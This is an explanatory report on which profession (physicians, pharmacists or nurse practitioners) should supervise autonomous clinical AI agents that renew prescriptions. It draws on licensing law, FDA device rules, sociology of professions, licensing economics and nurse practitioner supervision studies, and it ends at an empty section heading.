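# Which profession should supervise autonomous clinical AI agents

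## How licences, scopes of practice and supervision work

Autonomous clinical AI agents are software that carries out a clinical task, such as renewing a prescription, without a clinician deciding each case first. Patients in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through such an agent since January 2026. American law reserves most such tasks for people with a professional licence, and often requires the holder of one licence to work under the oversight of someone who holds another. Software has no licence, yet someone must have the authority to review what it does, approve it and stop it. Physicians have a claim to that authority because their licence is the broadest, pharmacists because they already check prescriptions, and nurse practitioners because they write many of them. These professions were arguing about who may oversee whom long before clinical AI existed, and state licensing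 law sets the terms of that argument.

### Licences and scope of practice

A professional licence is a state's permission to do work that would otherwise be illegal. Modern medical licensing dates from the late nineteenth century, when patients faced a chaotic market of unevenly trained practitioners and dubious remedies (Bressman, 2026, *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*). The Flexner Report of 1910, a survey of North American medical schools, pushed training towards a common standard. Today each state has practice acts for its health professions. A practice act forbids people without a licence from doing the profession's work and lists the tasks that licence holders may perform, known as the profession's scope of practice.

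Under Utah's dental law, as amended by the Utah Legislature's *Dental Practice Amendments* (2025), the practice of dentistry includes diagnosing, treating, operating on and prescribing for the teeth, gums and jaws. It also includes calling oneself a dentist, because licensing law usually protects titles as well as tasks. Oregon has extended title protection to software. Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* describes a law there that bars chatbots from using the title "nurse". Utah also counts supervising dental hygienists as part of dentistry, which makes supervision itself a licensed task. Only a licensed dentist can be a hygienist's "supervising dentist", so a physician cannot take the role, however well qualified. A state that wants a profession to supervise software must likewise decide which profession's scope of practice will include that task.

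A scope of practice sets the outer limit on a professional's work. Within that limit, Utah's dentists and hygienists must also keep to work they are competent to do by education, training and experience. The gap between what a licence allows and what its holder is competent to do is widest for physicians, because their licence is general. A dermatologist's licence covers heart surgery, but hospitals, insurers and the threat of a lawsuit keep dermatologists from performing it.

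States administer all this through a licensing board, made up mostly of members of the profession, and usually a department of civil servants above or beside it. In some states the board issues licences and disciplines their holders, but in Utah a division of the Department of Commerce issues the licences and writes the rules "in collaboration with" the board. This difference matters in practice. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the state's medical board wanted the pilot halted in July 2026, and patients could still use it in November.

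Seven professions come up repeatedly in these disputes. Their authority to prescribe ranges from full to almost none, and for most of them it varies by state.

| Profession | Work | Authority to prescribe |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | Diagnose and treat any condition | All medicines |
| Nurse practitioners | Registered nurses with graduate training who diagnose and treat | In every state, though some require an agreement with a physician |
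| Physician assistants | Clinicians with general medical training who usually work with a physician | In every state, mostly under a physician's supervision or an agreement with one |
| Nurse anaesthetists | Registered nurses with graduate training who give anaesthesia | Choose and give drugs during a procedure; authority to write prescriptions varies |
| Pharmacists | Check and dispense medicines | Usually limited to certain medicines, such as vaccines, or to changes in treatment under an agreement with a physician |
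| Optometrists | Examine eyes and treat some eye diseases (ophthalmologists, by contrast, are physicians) | Glasses, contact lenses and some eye medicines |
| Dental hygienists | Clean teeth, assess gums and give preventive care | None in most states |

### The ladder of supervision

Under a supervision requirement, one party may do a task only if a member of a named profession oversees it. These requirements vary in strictness, and Utah's dental law includes nearly the whole range.

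Under direct supervision, the strictest level, the dentist must be present and available face to face when and where the work happens, as when a dentist stays in the treatment room while an assistant works. Under indirect supervision, the dentist need only be in the building and able to come at once. Utah requires this level when a hygienist gives a patient nitrous oxide. Under general supervision, the dentist must have authorised the work and be available for consultation, but need not be in the building. Utah hygienists can inject local anaesthetic under general supervision, though they needed indirect supervision before the legislature changed the rule in 2025.

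A collaborative agreement is looser than general supervision. It is a written contract in which a member of one profession sets out in advance what a member of another may do, and it typically provides for consultation or record review. Utah's hygienists could practise under a written agreement with a dentist until the 2025 amendments removed that option. Many nurse practitioners in other states still work under such an agreement with a physician.

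The least supervised level is independent practice. A Utah hygienist may work without a supervising dentist in a "public health setting", such as a school, a nursing home or the home of a patient who cannot walk. Anaesthetics and X-rays still need a dentist's supervision. The hygienist must notify the division once, accept liability for the work and carry insurance for it. Each patient must receive a consent form explaining that the treatment is no substitute for a dentist's examination, and anyone whose needs exceed the hygienist's scope must be referred to a dentist. Supervision had determined, among other things, who pays for mistakes and where difficult cases go, so the legislature had to reassign those responsibilities when it removed the supervisor.

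The top three levels of supervision differ mainly in where the supervisor is. This makes sense for people, because a dentist down the corridor can hear a commotion and a nervous hygienist can easily go and ask for help. It makes much less sense for software, which may handle a request in a minute at three in the morning. A physician in the same building as the server is no better placed to catch the software's errors than one in another state.

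### Device law and practice law

States license clinicians, but regulation of the products they use is mostly federal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a drug or medical device may go on the market, and it does not regulate the practice of medicine. Software that advised a clinician fitted this arrangement fairly well, because the FDA could regulate the software and the state could regulate the clinician. An autonomous agent is a product that does a licensed clinician's work, so there is a case for applying both federal product law and state licensing law to it.

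The federal side of the line is clearest in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued in January 2026. It interprets a provision of the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 that takes some software out of the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, a piece of software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing or the readings of a continuous glucose monitor.
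2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional, and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

An agent that renews prescriptions might well meet the first two criteria. It fails the others because no professional stands between the software and the patient to receive a recommendation and review its basis. For the same reason, the FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device, and gives the example of a program that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin. The fourth criterion also reflects the agency's concern about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it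 is wrong. The FDA considers this bias worse when a decision is urgent, so it does not extend the exemption to software for time-critical decisions.

An agent that counts as a device can be sold legally, but its maker ordinarily needs the FDA's permission unless the FDA has exempted that type of product or chosen not to enforce the requirement. The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support software is not itself binding. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists patient-facing tools among the matters on which the guidance gives developers little help.

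A footnote in the guidance defines "health care professional" as anyone whom a state licenses, registers or certifies to give health care. The FDA's examples include nurse practitioners, pharmacists, dentists, social workers and technologists as well as physicians. How federal device law treats the software depends on whether a qualified human can check it, and the law does not rank the professions. Any rule that the human must be a physician has to come from elsewhere, usually state law or an employer.

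Utah and Doctronic, the company behind the prescription pilot, maintain that prescribing falls under practice law and is therefore a state matter. Bressman, writing in April 2026, thought the pilot met the FDA's definition of a device and noted that the agency had not commented publicly on the pilot. Congress could settle the matter. Under H.R. 238, an AI prescriber would need both authorisation from the state and approval from the FDA, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025). The bill had not left committee when Bressman wrote.

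### What the FDA has cleared

LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) noted in *The Clinician's Veto* that the FDA had cleared no autonomous AI prescribing service by June 2026, and the agency appears to have cleared none between then and early December. It has, however, cleared software that changes the dose of a drug the patient already takes.

UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, talks to people with type 2 diabetes by voice or text and gives them instructions about their insulin. McGuireWoods, a law firm, says it uses large language models to communicate with patients. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the formula for adjustment, and the software computes instructions within those limits. The language models do not determine the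 doses. The FDA required no clinical study and relied on usability tests and software documentation to find UpDoc substantially equivalent to an older product.

MODI, an app from DreaMed Diabetes, reads a continuous glucose monitor and tells adults with type 2 diabetes how to change their injections. Pennic (2026) reported in *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI* that clinicians do not have to set rigid dosing limits beforehand or approve each change. A clinician still has to prescribe the app, but no licensed professional decides on the dose between visits. This makes MODI an autonomous clinical agent in the sense used here, although it does not issue prescriptions.

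In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it says is neither guidance nor policy. The paper grades software by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. In one example, recounted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA places software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat at lower risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The paper leaves aside whether the FDA has the power to regulate such products fully, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reported doubts among legal experts about the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

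### Four powers in one word

When a dentist supervises a hygienist, one person usually writes the treatment plan, answers questions, checks the results and stops the work if something is wrong, so there is rarely a reason to separate these parts of supervision. Supervision of an AI agent does need to be separated into parts, because four powers can easily be held by different people: setting the rules the agent follows, approving individual decisions, auditing decisions afterwards, and stopping the agent.

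Suppose a woman who has taken lisinopril for her blood pressure for three years asks an agent to renew it. A panel of physicians has put lisinopril on the agent's permitted list but requires the agent to pass the case to a human if the patient is pregnant or has had no recent kidney test. A nurse practitioner at her clinic reads the request and approves it. The following month, a pharmacist who works for neither the clinic nor the software company checks a sample of renewals, including hers, for drug interactions the agent missed. An official in the state's licensing department receives the pharmacist's findings and can suspend the agent across the state.

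One profession is unlikely to be best placed for all four of these jobs, because each requires something different. The panel needs to know the drug, the nurse practitioner needs to know the patient, and the pharmacist needs time and independence more than familiarity with the patient. The official needs legal authority and, ideally, no share in the revenue.

Real systems already divide the powers in different ways. UpDoc's clinicians set the rules for each patient but do not approve each dose. In the one prospective trial of autonomous prescribing that LaRocco and colleagues could find, an algorithm prescribed an immunosuppressant to prevent or treat a complication of transplants. Physicians could veto individual prescriptions, but that power did not let them switch the system off. In Utah, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Doctronic's design has its own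 physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines beforehand and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the agent calls on a clinician only when its rules require it, so whoever writes the rules decides which cases a clinician sees once this temporary stage of review ends.

Prescribers are reluctant to give up the power to approve prescriptions. LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 of them, three-quarters of them physicians, and found that only 23.5% supported letting an AI refill even low-risk drugs for uncomplicated patients without a clinician's sign-off. Support was 5% or less for new prescriptions. The sample was small and came from email lists, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the opposition was substantial. Respondents accepted more personal responsibility for a bad outcome when the agent had referred the case to them and they had agreed with it, and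 placed more on the organisations behind the agent when it had acted alone.

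## Why professions fight over who supervises whom

The prescribers who answered LaRocco and colleagues' survey may have wanted to keep their sign-off to protect patients or to protect their own work. A survey cannot easily separate the two motives, and many respondents probably had both. Sociologists have studied how professions come to control a kind of work, and economists have studied who gains when the law enforces that control. Most of their theories predate clinical AI, but fairly definite predictions about supervision follow from them.

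### Abbott's theory of jurisdiction

The standard sociological account is Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988). Earlier writers had mostly traced how individual professions acquired schools, associations and codes of ethics, but Abbott began with the work itself. A profession's jurisdiction is its recognised claim to control a kind of work. Because two professions can seldom both fully control the same task, a gain for one is usually a loss for another. Abbott therefore treated the professions as a single system, in which a new technology or law can set off disputes even among professions it doesn't directly affect.

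In this theory, professional work consists of diagnosis, inference and treatment. For the woman who wants her lisinopril renewed, diagnosis means sorting her request into a category the profession recognises, such as well-controlled high blood pressure, and treatment is the renewal. Inference is the reasoning between the two, which matters when the category does not settle the treatment. For example, she may have started taking ibuprofen every day for a bad knee. Ibuprofen and lisinopril together can harm the kidneys, so someone has to work out what to do.

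Most renewals need little inference. Abbott thought a profession has trouble defending such work because outsiders can see that it follows a rule. This helps explain why a company would begin with renewals rather than new diagnoses. The real disagreement is over how routine renewals are. The company can say they are routine, and a physician can answer that some only look routine until someone with the right training asks about the knee.

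Professions press their claims in the workplace, before the public and in law. According to *Situating Multidisciplinary Practice Within Social History* (Nnona, 2006), a newcomer usually starts in the workplace, often by serving people whom the established profession neglects, and shows that it can do the job. It then seeks public support and usually turns to legislatures and courts last. Psychologists began by giving mental tests, argued from the universities for a larger role in treatment, and eventually won insurance payments and recognition as independent practitioners. The established profession typically responds by calling the newcomers quacks.

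Prescribing agents have had to take these steps in a different order. A psychologist could quietly start doing more than testing, but a pharmacy needs a legally valid prescription, so Utah had to suspend some of its rules before Doctronic's agent could renew prescriptions. The argument about supervision therefore began before there was much of a workplace record to draw on.

The law may assign control of work differently from how people divide it in practice. *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986), in which Abbott tried out the theory on lawyers, mentions the national agreements that American lawyers reached with accountants, real estate agents and others between 1937 and 1944. Abbott paid these agreements little attention because they had little to do with the workplace, and practitioners in the other professions ignored the state-level versions. A rule about supervising AI could also have little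 effect on practice. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (2026), an interview study, both physicians and nurses expected people to remain accountable for what an agent did, but physicians talked more about answering for a bad outcome, and nurses more about noticing the error and stepping in. A law could name the physician as supervisor while a nurse catches most of the errors.

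Professions rarely win full control, so most disputes end in a compromise. *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries* (Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2011) summarises five limited settlements that Abbott listed besides full control. Each has an equivalent for an agent that renews prescriptions.

| Settlement | Who controls the work | Equivalent for an AI agent |
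|---|---|---|
| Full jurisdiction | One profession alone | Physicians keep all renewals, and the agent may issue none |
| Subordination | The established profession directs a lower-ranking group | The agent renews prescriptions under a physician who can overrule it |
| Intellectual jurisdiction | The established profession controls the knowledge and lets others practise | Physicians write the agent's rules, and a company runs it without them |
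| Division of labour | Two groups take separate parts of the task as equals | The agent handles stable renewals, and clinicians handle new prescriptions and changes of dose |
| Advisory jurisdiction | One group may interpret or partly modify what another does | A pharmacist may query or amend the agent's renewals but does not direct it |
| Client differentiation | Different groups serve different clients | The agent serves people who have no regular clinician |

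A state can combine several of these arrangements for one product, because they correspond roughly to different powers over an agent. Whoever sets the agent's rules has intellectual jurisdiction, whoever approves its decisions holds it in subordination, and an auditor who cannot stop it has something close to an advisory role. For an established profession, subordinating the agent is the best arrangement short of full control. A profession that cannot keep an agent out of its field therefore has good reason to ask to supervise it.

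A profession that wants to supervise clinical AI agents competes with the companies that sell them or with other professions that want the same role, since software has no professional association or ambitions of its own. Companies have competed with professions before. *Jurisdictional Conflicts* used complaints about unqualified legal practice to identify lawyers' competitors, and found that they were mainly corporations in the United States and mainly the state in England.

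Kroezen and colleagues reviewed 124 publications and used Abbott's scheme to compare how nurses gained the authority to prescribe. Seven countries in their review had introduced nurse prescribing. In some, nurses shared full jurisdiction with physicians, while in others they could prescribe only under strict conditions and a physician's supervision. Nurses appeared to get wider authority where the change was meant to improve efficiency. If software follows the same pattern, agents will get the lightest supervision where governments adopt them to save money, which is not necessarily where they are safest.

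The number of available staff does not determine the settlement either. Schönfelder and Nilsen (2016), in *An ideal-typical model for comparing interprofessional relations and skill mix*, note that Sweden and Germany had almost the same ratio of nurses to physicians, yet Swedish nurses had a high degree of autonomy and German nurses worked under physicians' authority. They also criticize Abbott's concept of jurisdiction, fairly, for lacking measures that researchers can test. The theory describes the possible outcomes of a dispute well, but it predicts much less well which one will occur, and it does not rank them by their effects on patients.

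### Medicine's control over other occupations

Eliot Freidson, another American sociologist, had earlier asked why so many health occupations work under physicians. In *Profession of Medicine* (1970), he argued that medicine controls its own work and much of the work of other health occupations. Physicians discover or approve most of the knowledge that these occupations learn. Workers in these occupations assist with diagnosis and treatment but don't replace the physician, usually act on a physician's orders, and have less public prestige. Freidson thought medicine owed its position to the support of political and social elites as well as to its skill. *Boundary work and social closure*, a textbook chapter, describes control over referrals and clinical decisions as a way for medicine to shelter itself from the market.

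An AI agent's escalation rules work like referrals. If the agent must pass every difficult case to a physician, physicians keep their central position even if they no longer see the easy cases. But the physicians Freidson described gave the orders, and with an AI agent it is less clear who is in charge. Doctronic's own physicians review its agent's renewals, so they answer to the company whose product they check.

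### Jurisdiction and clinical AI

Researchers have applied these theories to AI mainly in radiology and radiotherapy, where a clinician usually reviews the software's output. *The AI of the Beholder* (Scarbrough et al., 2024) treats AI as a "jurisdictional contestant", a rival for control of radiologists' work, and finds that differences within the profession shaped how its members responded. *Nothing new under the sun* (Avnoon and Oliver, 2023) examines how radiologists talk about AI and describes a specialty trying to keep its jurisdiction while accepting the technology.

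Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*, found almost no conflict. They interviewed 32 oncologists, radiographers, dosimetrists and clinical scientists at five English cancer centres that use AI to outline healthy organs on scans, so that the radiation can avoid them. One scientist said outlining took a person half an hour to two hours, and the software five or ten minutes. An oncologist estimated that about a quarter of the outlines needed adjusting and about 2% redoing from scratch. The staff were glad to be rid of the tedious work. They also took the software's odder mistakes, such as placing the top of a thigh bone outside the body, as evidence that they were still needed.

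Baeza and colleagues attribute the lack of conflict to what they call partial discard. Professions often pass whole routine tasks down to a lower-ranking group, but these clinicians gave away only the first draft. The oncologist still signed off the result, so nobody challenged the oncologist's authority. An autonomous agent removes that sign-off, the step that prevented conflict in these hospitals. If the explanation is right, professions may welcome a very capable AI that writes drafts but resist a much simpler one that makes decisions. That preference would not show that the drafting system was safer, because interviews about how staff feel do not measure how many errors an oncologist catches.

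The evidence on autonomous agents is thin. *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy* (2025), a review of earlier research, found only two studies on AI and physicians' authority over other professionals. Older disputes between human professions are therefore still the best guide to how a fight over supervising an agent might go.

### Two economic accounts of licensing

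One economic argument for licensing is that patients are poor judges of medical skill. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) showed how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of what they sell and buyers do not. His main example was used cars, and he mentioned the licensing of doctors as one remedy.

The same arithmetic applies to clinicians. Suppose their skill is spread evenly from 0 to 100. In the time a visit takes, a clinician of skill *q* could earn *q* dollars in other work, and the visit is worth 1.5*q* dollars to a patient. Every clinician is worth hiring, but patients cannot see *q*, so they will pay only what a visit is worth on average. At a price of *p* dollars, the clinicians who stay have skill between 0 and *p*. Their average skill is *p*/2, so an average visit is worth 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, which is less than the price. Patients then offer less, the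 best remaining clinicians leave, and the average falls again, until nobody is left.

A minimum standard can stop this, as Hayne Leland showed in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979). With the figures above, suppose the state bars everyone whose skill is below 40. The remaining clinicians average 70, patients will pay up to $105, and even the best clinician has no reason to leave. If the state raises the minimum to 80, the average rises to 90 and patients will pay up to $135. Clinicians who meet the new standard can earn $30 more per visit, but those between 40 and 80 lose their work, even though each was worth more to patients than they cost. A minimum of 40 therefore rescues the market, while a minimum of 80 mostly benefits the clinicians who meet it. Leland concluded that a profession allowed to set its own standard could set it too high or too low, and thought too high was more likely.

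*Medicine and Law as Model Professions* (2013) makes a related argument that professions are needed where private contracts and government regulation both systematically fail to protect people. A patient cannot write a contract that covers every way a prescription might go wrong, so they have to rely on someone's professional duty.

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) gives a much less flattering account of the professions, in which occupations often seek regulation for their own benefit. A few thousand practitioners may each gain a great deal from a rule that keeps competitors out, while each of several million customers loses a little. Only the practitioners organise, so politicians hear mainly from them.

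The labour economist Morris Kleiner has spent much of his career testing such claims. Kleiner and Alan Krueger (2013) found that American workers who needed a licence earned about 18% more than similar workers who did not. This could be because licences keep out rivals or because they make workers better at their jobs. Kleiner also found, across several occupations, that stricter rules often raised prices without a measurable gain in quality, which is more damaging to the case for licensing. Licensing boards made up of practitioners could easily adopt such rules, though federal antitrust law sets some limits on what these boards can do.

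Both accounts of licensing also apply to supervision. If licensing exists because patients cannot judge quality, a supervisor does part of the judging for them. We would then expect supervision to be strict where mistakes are serious and a supervisor would catch them, and to loosen as the supervised party builds up a good record. If licensing exists to protect incomes, a supervision requirement makes competitors pay, and some of the money goes to the supervisor. We would then expect the requirement to appear wherever a newcomer threatens the profession's income, and to stay in place however good the newcomer's record becomes.

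The two accounts often predict the same rule. Suppose an agent can renew a prescription for $5, a clinic charges $40, and the law requires a physician to review each of the agent's renewals for $30. The review brings the agent's price close to the clinic's and pays physicians most of what they would otherwise lose. It might also catch a dangerous drug interaction every week. The accounts overlap most for high-risk, well-paid work, such as a specialist procedure in which a mistake can kill, because patients and the profession both have a lot to lose.

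### Four questions about a supervision requirement

The accounts differ more in the details they predict. Four questions follow from those differences:

1. Does the rule tighten as clinical risk rises?
2. Can anyone with shown competence qualify as a supervisor?
3. Does the rule specify what the supervisor must do?
4. Does the supervisor earn from the requirement?

A rule meant for safety should be strictest where an error would do the most harm, so a rule that is strictest where a profession earns the most may be meant to protect its income. Grading by risk is a common idea. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (2026) sorts agents into four tiers by how severe and direct the harm from an error could be, and members of the public quoted in *Cautious optimism* also wanted oversight to depend on risk. But legislators may choose one flat rule because it is easier to enforce or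 because they have no good model to copy. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (2026) found that existing frameworks do not clearly define how human oversight should scale with autonomy. A graded rule can also be self-serving if the profession decides what counts as high risk and draws the line around its best-paid work.

Patients benefit from a supervisor who catches errors, whatever the supervisor's title. A state could test who does this by planting known errors in a batch of prescription renewals and counting how many each profession finds. If pharmacists found as many as physicians, a rule excluding them would be hard to defend on safety grounds. Yet a licence is a familiar sign of competence and easy to check, so a state without such a test may sensibly start with the licences it already issues. Even a qualification formally open to every profession can shut some out in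 practice, for instance when the dominant profession writes the exam.

A supervisor who only lends a name protects nobody. A serious rule would specify how many decisions the supervisor reviews and how soon, how many agents one person may oversee, and whether that person can stop them. A rule that requires only a signature looks more like a way to collect a fee. Legislators may still write a vague rule in good faith. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* notes that current frameworks leave unclear what level of review remains meaningful, and legislators who do not know may prefer to trust professional judgement. A precise rule can also be written with bad intentions. For example, requiring a supervisor to spend ten minutes on every renewal could make the agent too expensive to compete.

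A supervisor who earns nothing from the work may do very little of it, so payment alone is not evidence of bias. How the supervisor's income depends on the decision matters more. A physician who loses a $40 visit every time the agent renews a prescription has a reason to find fault with the agent, while one on the company's payroll has a reason to approve. A fixed fee from an independent body would weaken both incentives, but someone would have to fund it.

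These questions can have mixed answers for a single law. Utah's rules for dental hygienists are stricter for some procedures than for others, yet they bar even a physician who specialises in anaesthesia from supervising the use of nitrous oxide. Legislators may have wanted to protect patients and also found it convenient to leave dentists in charge.

The profession's objection to an agent may still be correct even when the answers point clearly to self-protection. The people who know most about how renewals go wrong are those who do them for a living, and the agent would replace them, so a state that ignored everyone with something to lose would ignore most of the experts. If a medical society warns that an agent keeps renewing drugs for patients with failing kidneys, its motive is a good reason to check the claim against those patients' records. The motive matters more when the society says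 only that no one but a physician can understand prescribing, because the state can't check that. The company has an interest as well, since it saves money on every review that the state stops requiring. The state should also check the records when the company claims that the agent no longer needs a reviewer.

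## Physician supervision of nurse practitioners

Nurse practitioners have spent decades asking states to stop requiring physicians to oversee them, and this dispute has produced more evidence than any other about supervision. The profession began in the 1960s, when more physicians were specialising and access to care was getting worse. The United States now has about one nurse practitioner for every three physicians. Some states have removed the oversight requirement and others have kept it, so researchers can compare the two groups.

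Both sides tend to confuse two questions: whether nurse practitioners do as well as physicians, and whether their patients do better when a physician has to supervise the nurse practitioner. Nurse practitioners could do worse than physicians while supervision makes no difference, because the supervisor rarely sees the patient. They could also match physicians only because supervision works. The second question matters more to a state deciding whether an AI agent needs a reviewer, but researchers have studied the first far more.

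### Three kinds of state

The American Association of Nurse Practitioners sorts states into three groups in its *State Practice Environment*. In a full practice state, all nurse practitioners may diagnose, treat and prescribe, and they answer only to the board of nursing. A reduced practice state requires a career-long collaborative agreement with another health provider, or limits the settings in which they may do some of their work. A restricted practice state requires career-long supervision, delegation or team management. Becker's *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (2026) lists 27 full practice states plus Washington, D.C., 12 reduced and 11 restricted. Utah is a full practice state, so a nurse practitioner there can renew a lisinopril prescription without involving a physician.

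Some states fall between these groups. New Jersey, which Becker's lists as reduced, passed a law in March 2026 that exempts some nurses from the "joint protocol" they previously needed with a physician. According to the New Jersey Senate Judiciary Committee's *Statement to Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 2996* (2026), the exemption covers nurses who have more than 5,000 hours of advanced practice, provide primary or behavioural health care, and do not practise general obstetrics. In Wisconsin, advanced practice nurses can now apply to work without a collaborating physician. However, Reynolds (2026) warned in *Wisconsin lets APRNs practice without physicians* that Medicare's billing rules may still require one even when state law does not.

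The law lets the people who sign a collaborative agreement decide much of its content, including the list of permitted drugs and the amount of oversight. *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence* (Morrell, Shachar and Weiss, 2022) reviews these agreements and proposes similar ones for AI. States add their own conditions. Arkansas keeps controlled substances out of the agreement, and Florida expects the physician to direct the specific course of treatment. Missouri has required physicians to review at least 10% of a nurse practitioner's charts every two weeks. Texas generally lets one physician delegate prescribing to no more than seven full-time nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

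Signing a collaborative agreement with a nurse does not necessarily make a physician responsible for each patient. Medicaid once paid a higher rate for services that eligible physicians provided or personally supervised, and personal supervision meant accepting professional responsibility and legal liability for the services. *In our state, advanced practice nurses must have a collaborative practice agreement* (2020), a response from federal officials, said that such an agreement did not appear to count as personal supervision unless the physician also had to accept responsibility for the nurse's services.

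### What physicians do for the fee

The best data on these agreements come from a 2017 survey by the National Council of State Boards of Nursing. *The Economic Burden and Practice Restrictions Associated With Collaborative Practice Agreements* (Martin and Alexander, 2019) analyses answers from 8,701 advanced practice nurses, four-fifths of them nurse practitioners, in 29 states that restricted at least one type of advanced practice nurse. Only 57% said their supervising physician reviewed patient records, and half spoke to that physician in person at least once a month. Nearly all (94%) had discussed at least one case with a member of their physician team in the past month, but many of them might have done so without an agreement.

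One in five respondents said they or their employer paid the physician a fee. Those who paid out of their own pocket paid a median of $650 to set up the agreement and $500 a month to maintain it. Eight respondents reported paying more than $20,000 to set one up, and the highest amount was $50,000.

Fees were most common where the physician was least likely to see the nurse's work. About a third of nurses whose physician worked in a different facility reported a fee, compared with 13% of those who shared an office. The share was 54% in practices run by nurses and 10% in practices run by physicians. Some of this has an innocent explanation, since a hospital that employs both people has no need for a separate fee, while an outside physician gives up time and takes on some legal risk for someone else's clinic. The Council also favours full practice authority, and nurses who resented their fees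 may have been more likely to respond. Even so, the typical agreement does poorly on two of the earlier tests: whether a rule specifies the supervisor's duties and whether the supervisor earns money from the agreement.

Banning supervision fees while still requiring supervision could make things worse. WSB-TV's *Nurse practitioners say new guidance from state may end up closing down* (2026) reported that a new interpretation of Georgia law prohibits payment for a supervising doctor's services. Nurse practitioners there said clinics might have to close. If few physicians will supervise without pay, nurse practitioners who can't find a supervisor will be unable to stay in business.

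### Do nurse practitioners perform as well as physicians?

In the best-known trial, published in *JAMA* in 2000, Mundinger, Kane, Lenz and their colleagues reported on 1,316 patients they had randomly assigned to a nurse practitioner or a primary care physician. The patients, most of them Hispanic, had come through the emergency room or urgent care centre of a New York hospital. According to *Medical Economics*, the nurse practitioners worked in an independent practice, could prescribe and admit patients to hospital, and had to meet the same productivity requirements as the physicians.

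After six months the two groups had similar health, and they used health services at similar rates over six months and a year. Among patients with high blood pressure, those who saw a nurse practitioner had a lower diastolic reading (the second number). Patients rated physicians slightly higher on one of four measures of satisfaction (4.2 versus 4.1 out of 5).

FPM's *NPs rival MDs in primary care, says study* (2000) quoted the internist Harold Sox, who wrote in the same issue of *JAMA* that the evidence for treating the professions as interchangeable was "far from convincing". According to California Healthline's *JAMA: Nurses' Primary Care Outcomes Rival MDs'*, the American Medical Association (AMA) objected to the study's "narrow population" of mostly healthy, middle-aged Hispanic women. Six months is also a short time to see the effects of badly managed diabetes. These caveats are fair,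 but they give no reason to think that nurse practitioners did worse.

Later research has mostly agreed with the trial. Kilpatrick and colleagues (2024) reviewed 117 systematic reviews covering 1,653 studies of advanced practice nursing worldwide. According to the summary in AANP's *Literature on Quality of Nurse Practitioner Practice*, most reviews found care by nurse practitioners as good as or better than the alternative, and no outcome consistently favoured the alternative. An earlier review of reviews, *Identifying indicators sensitive to primary healthcare nurse practitioner practice*, includes an exception. In one study, 66 patients with lung disease were hospitalised in the nurse practitioner group, compared with 42 in the physician group.

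A large number of reviews can be weaker evidence than it seems, because several may count the same trial, and a small trial that finds no difference does not show that there was none. In an older review, Laurant and colleagues (2005) warned that only one of the included studies was large enough to test whether the care was equivalent. Studies of patient records can be much larger, but clinics don't assign patients at random. ACP's *Diabetes outcomes similar when primary care provided by NPs, PAs, or physicians* (2018) describes one such study, of 368,481 patients in the Veterans Affairs (VA) health system. Blood sugar, blood pressure and cholesterol did not differ significantly by the profession of the primary care provider, though the physicians may have had patients who were harder to treat.

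In *The Productivity of Professions* (2022), Chan and Chen studied 1.1 million daytime visits to 44 VA emergency departments in the three years after December 2016, when the VA stopped requiring physicians to supervise nurse practitioners. They used the staff rota to separate the effect of who treated a patient from the effect of how sick the patient was. At the same department and a similar time, a patient is more likely to see a nurse practitioner when two are on duty than when none is. Departments usually set the rota months ahead, so the number on duty should be unrelated to how sick that day's patients are. Chan and Chen checked this and found that patients' characteristics barely varied with the number on duty. If outcomes do vary with it, the likely cause is who treated the patients.

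The correction reversed the result. In the raw data, nurse practitioners look better on every measure because they saw healthier patients.

| Measure | Nurse practitioners' patients | Physicians' patients | Estimated effect of seeing a nurse practitioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | 120 minutes | 175 minutes | 11% longer |
| Cost of the visit | $813 | $978 | 7% higher |
| Preventable hospitalisation within 30 days | 0.8% | 1.4% | 20% higher |

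Preventable hospitalisations are rare, so the 20% increase amounts to roughly one extra case for every 400 patients. Chan and Chen found no statistically significant effect on deaths. Nurse practitioners ordered more scans and consultations, which suggests they were less sure of their decisions. On some measures, the gap with physicians was narrower among nurse practitioners who had treated more patients, which somewhat supports experience thresholds like New Jersey's. The gap was also smaller for simpler cases, which may be why the primary care studies found so little difference.

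Clinicians differed far more within each profession than the two professions differed on average. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner would be more productive than a randomly chosen physician up to 38% of the time. Within either profession, a fairly poor clinician added about $900,000 more to medical spending each year than a fairly good one, roughly three times the average gap between the professions.

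### Does supervision change the results?

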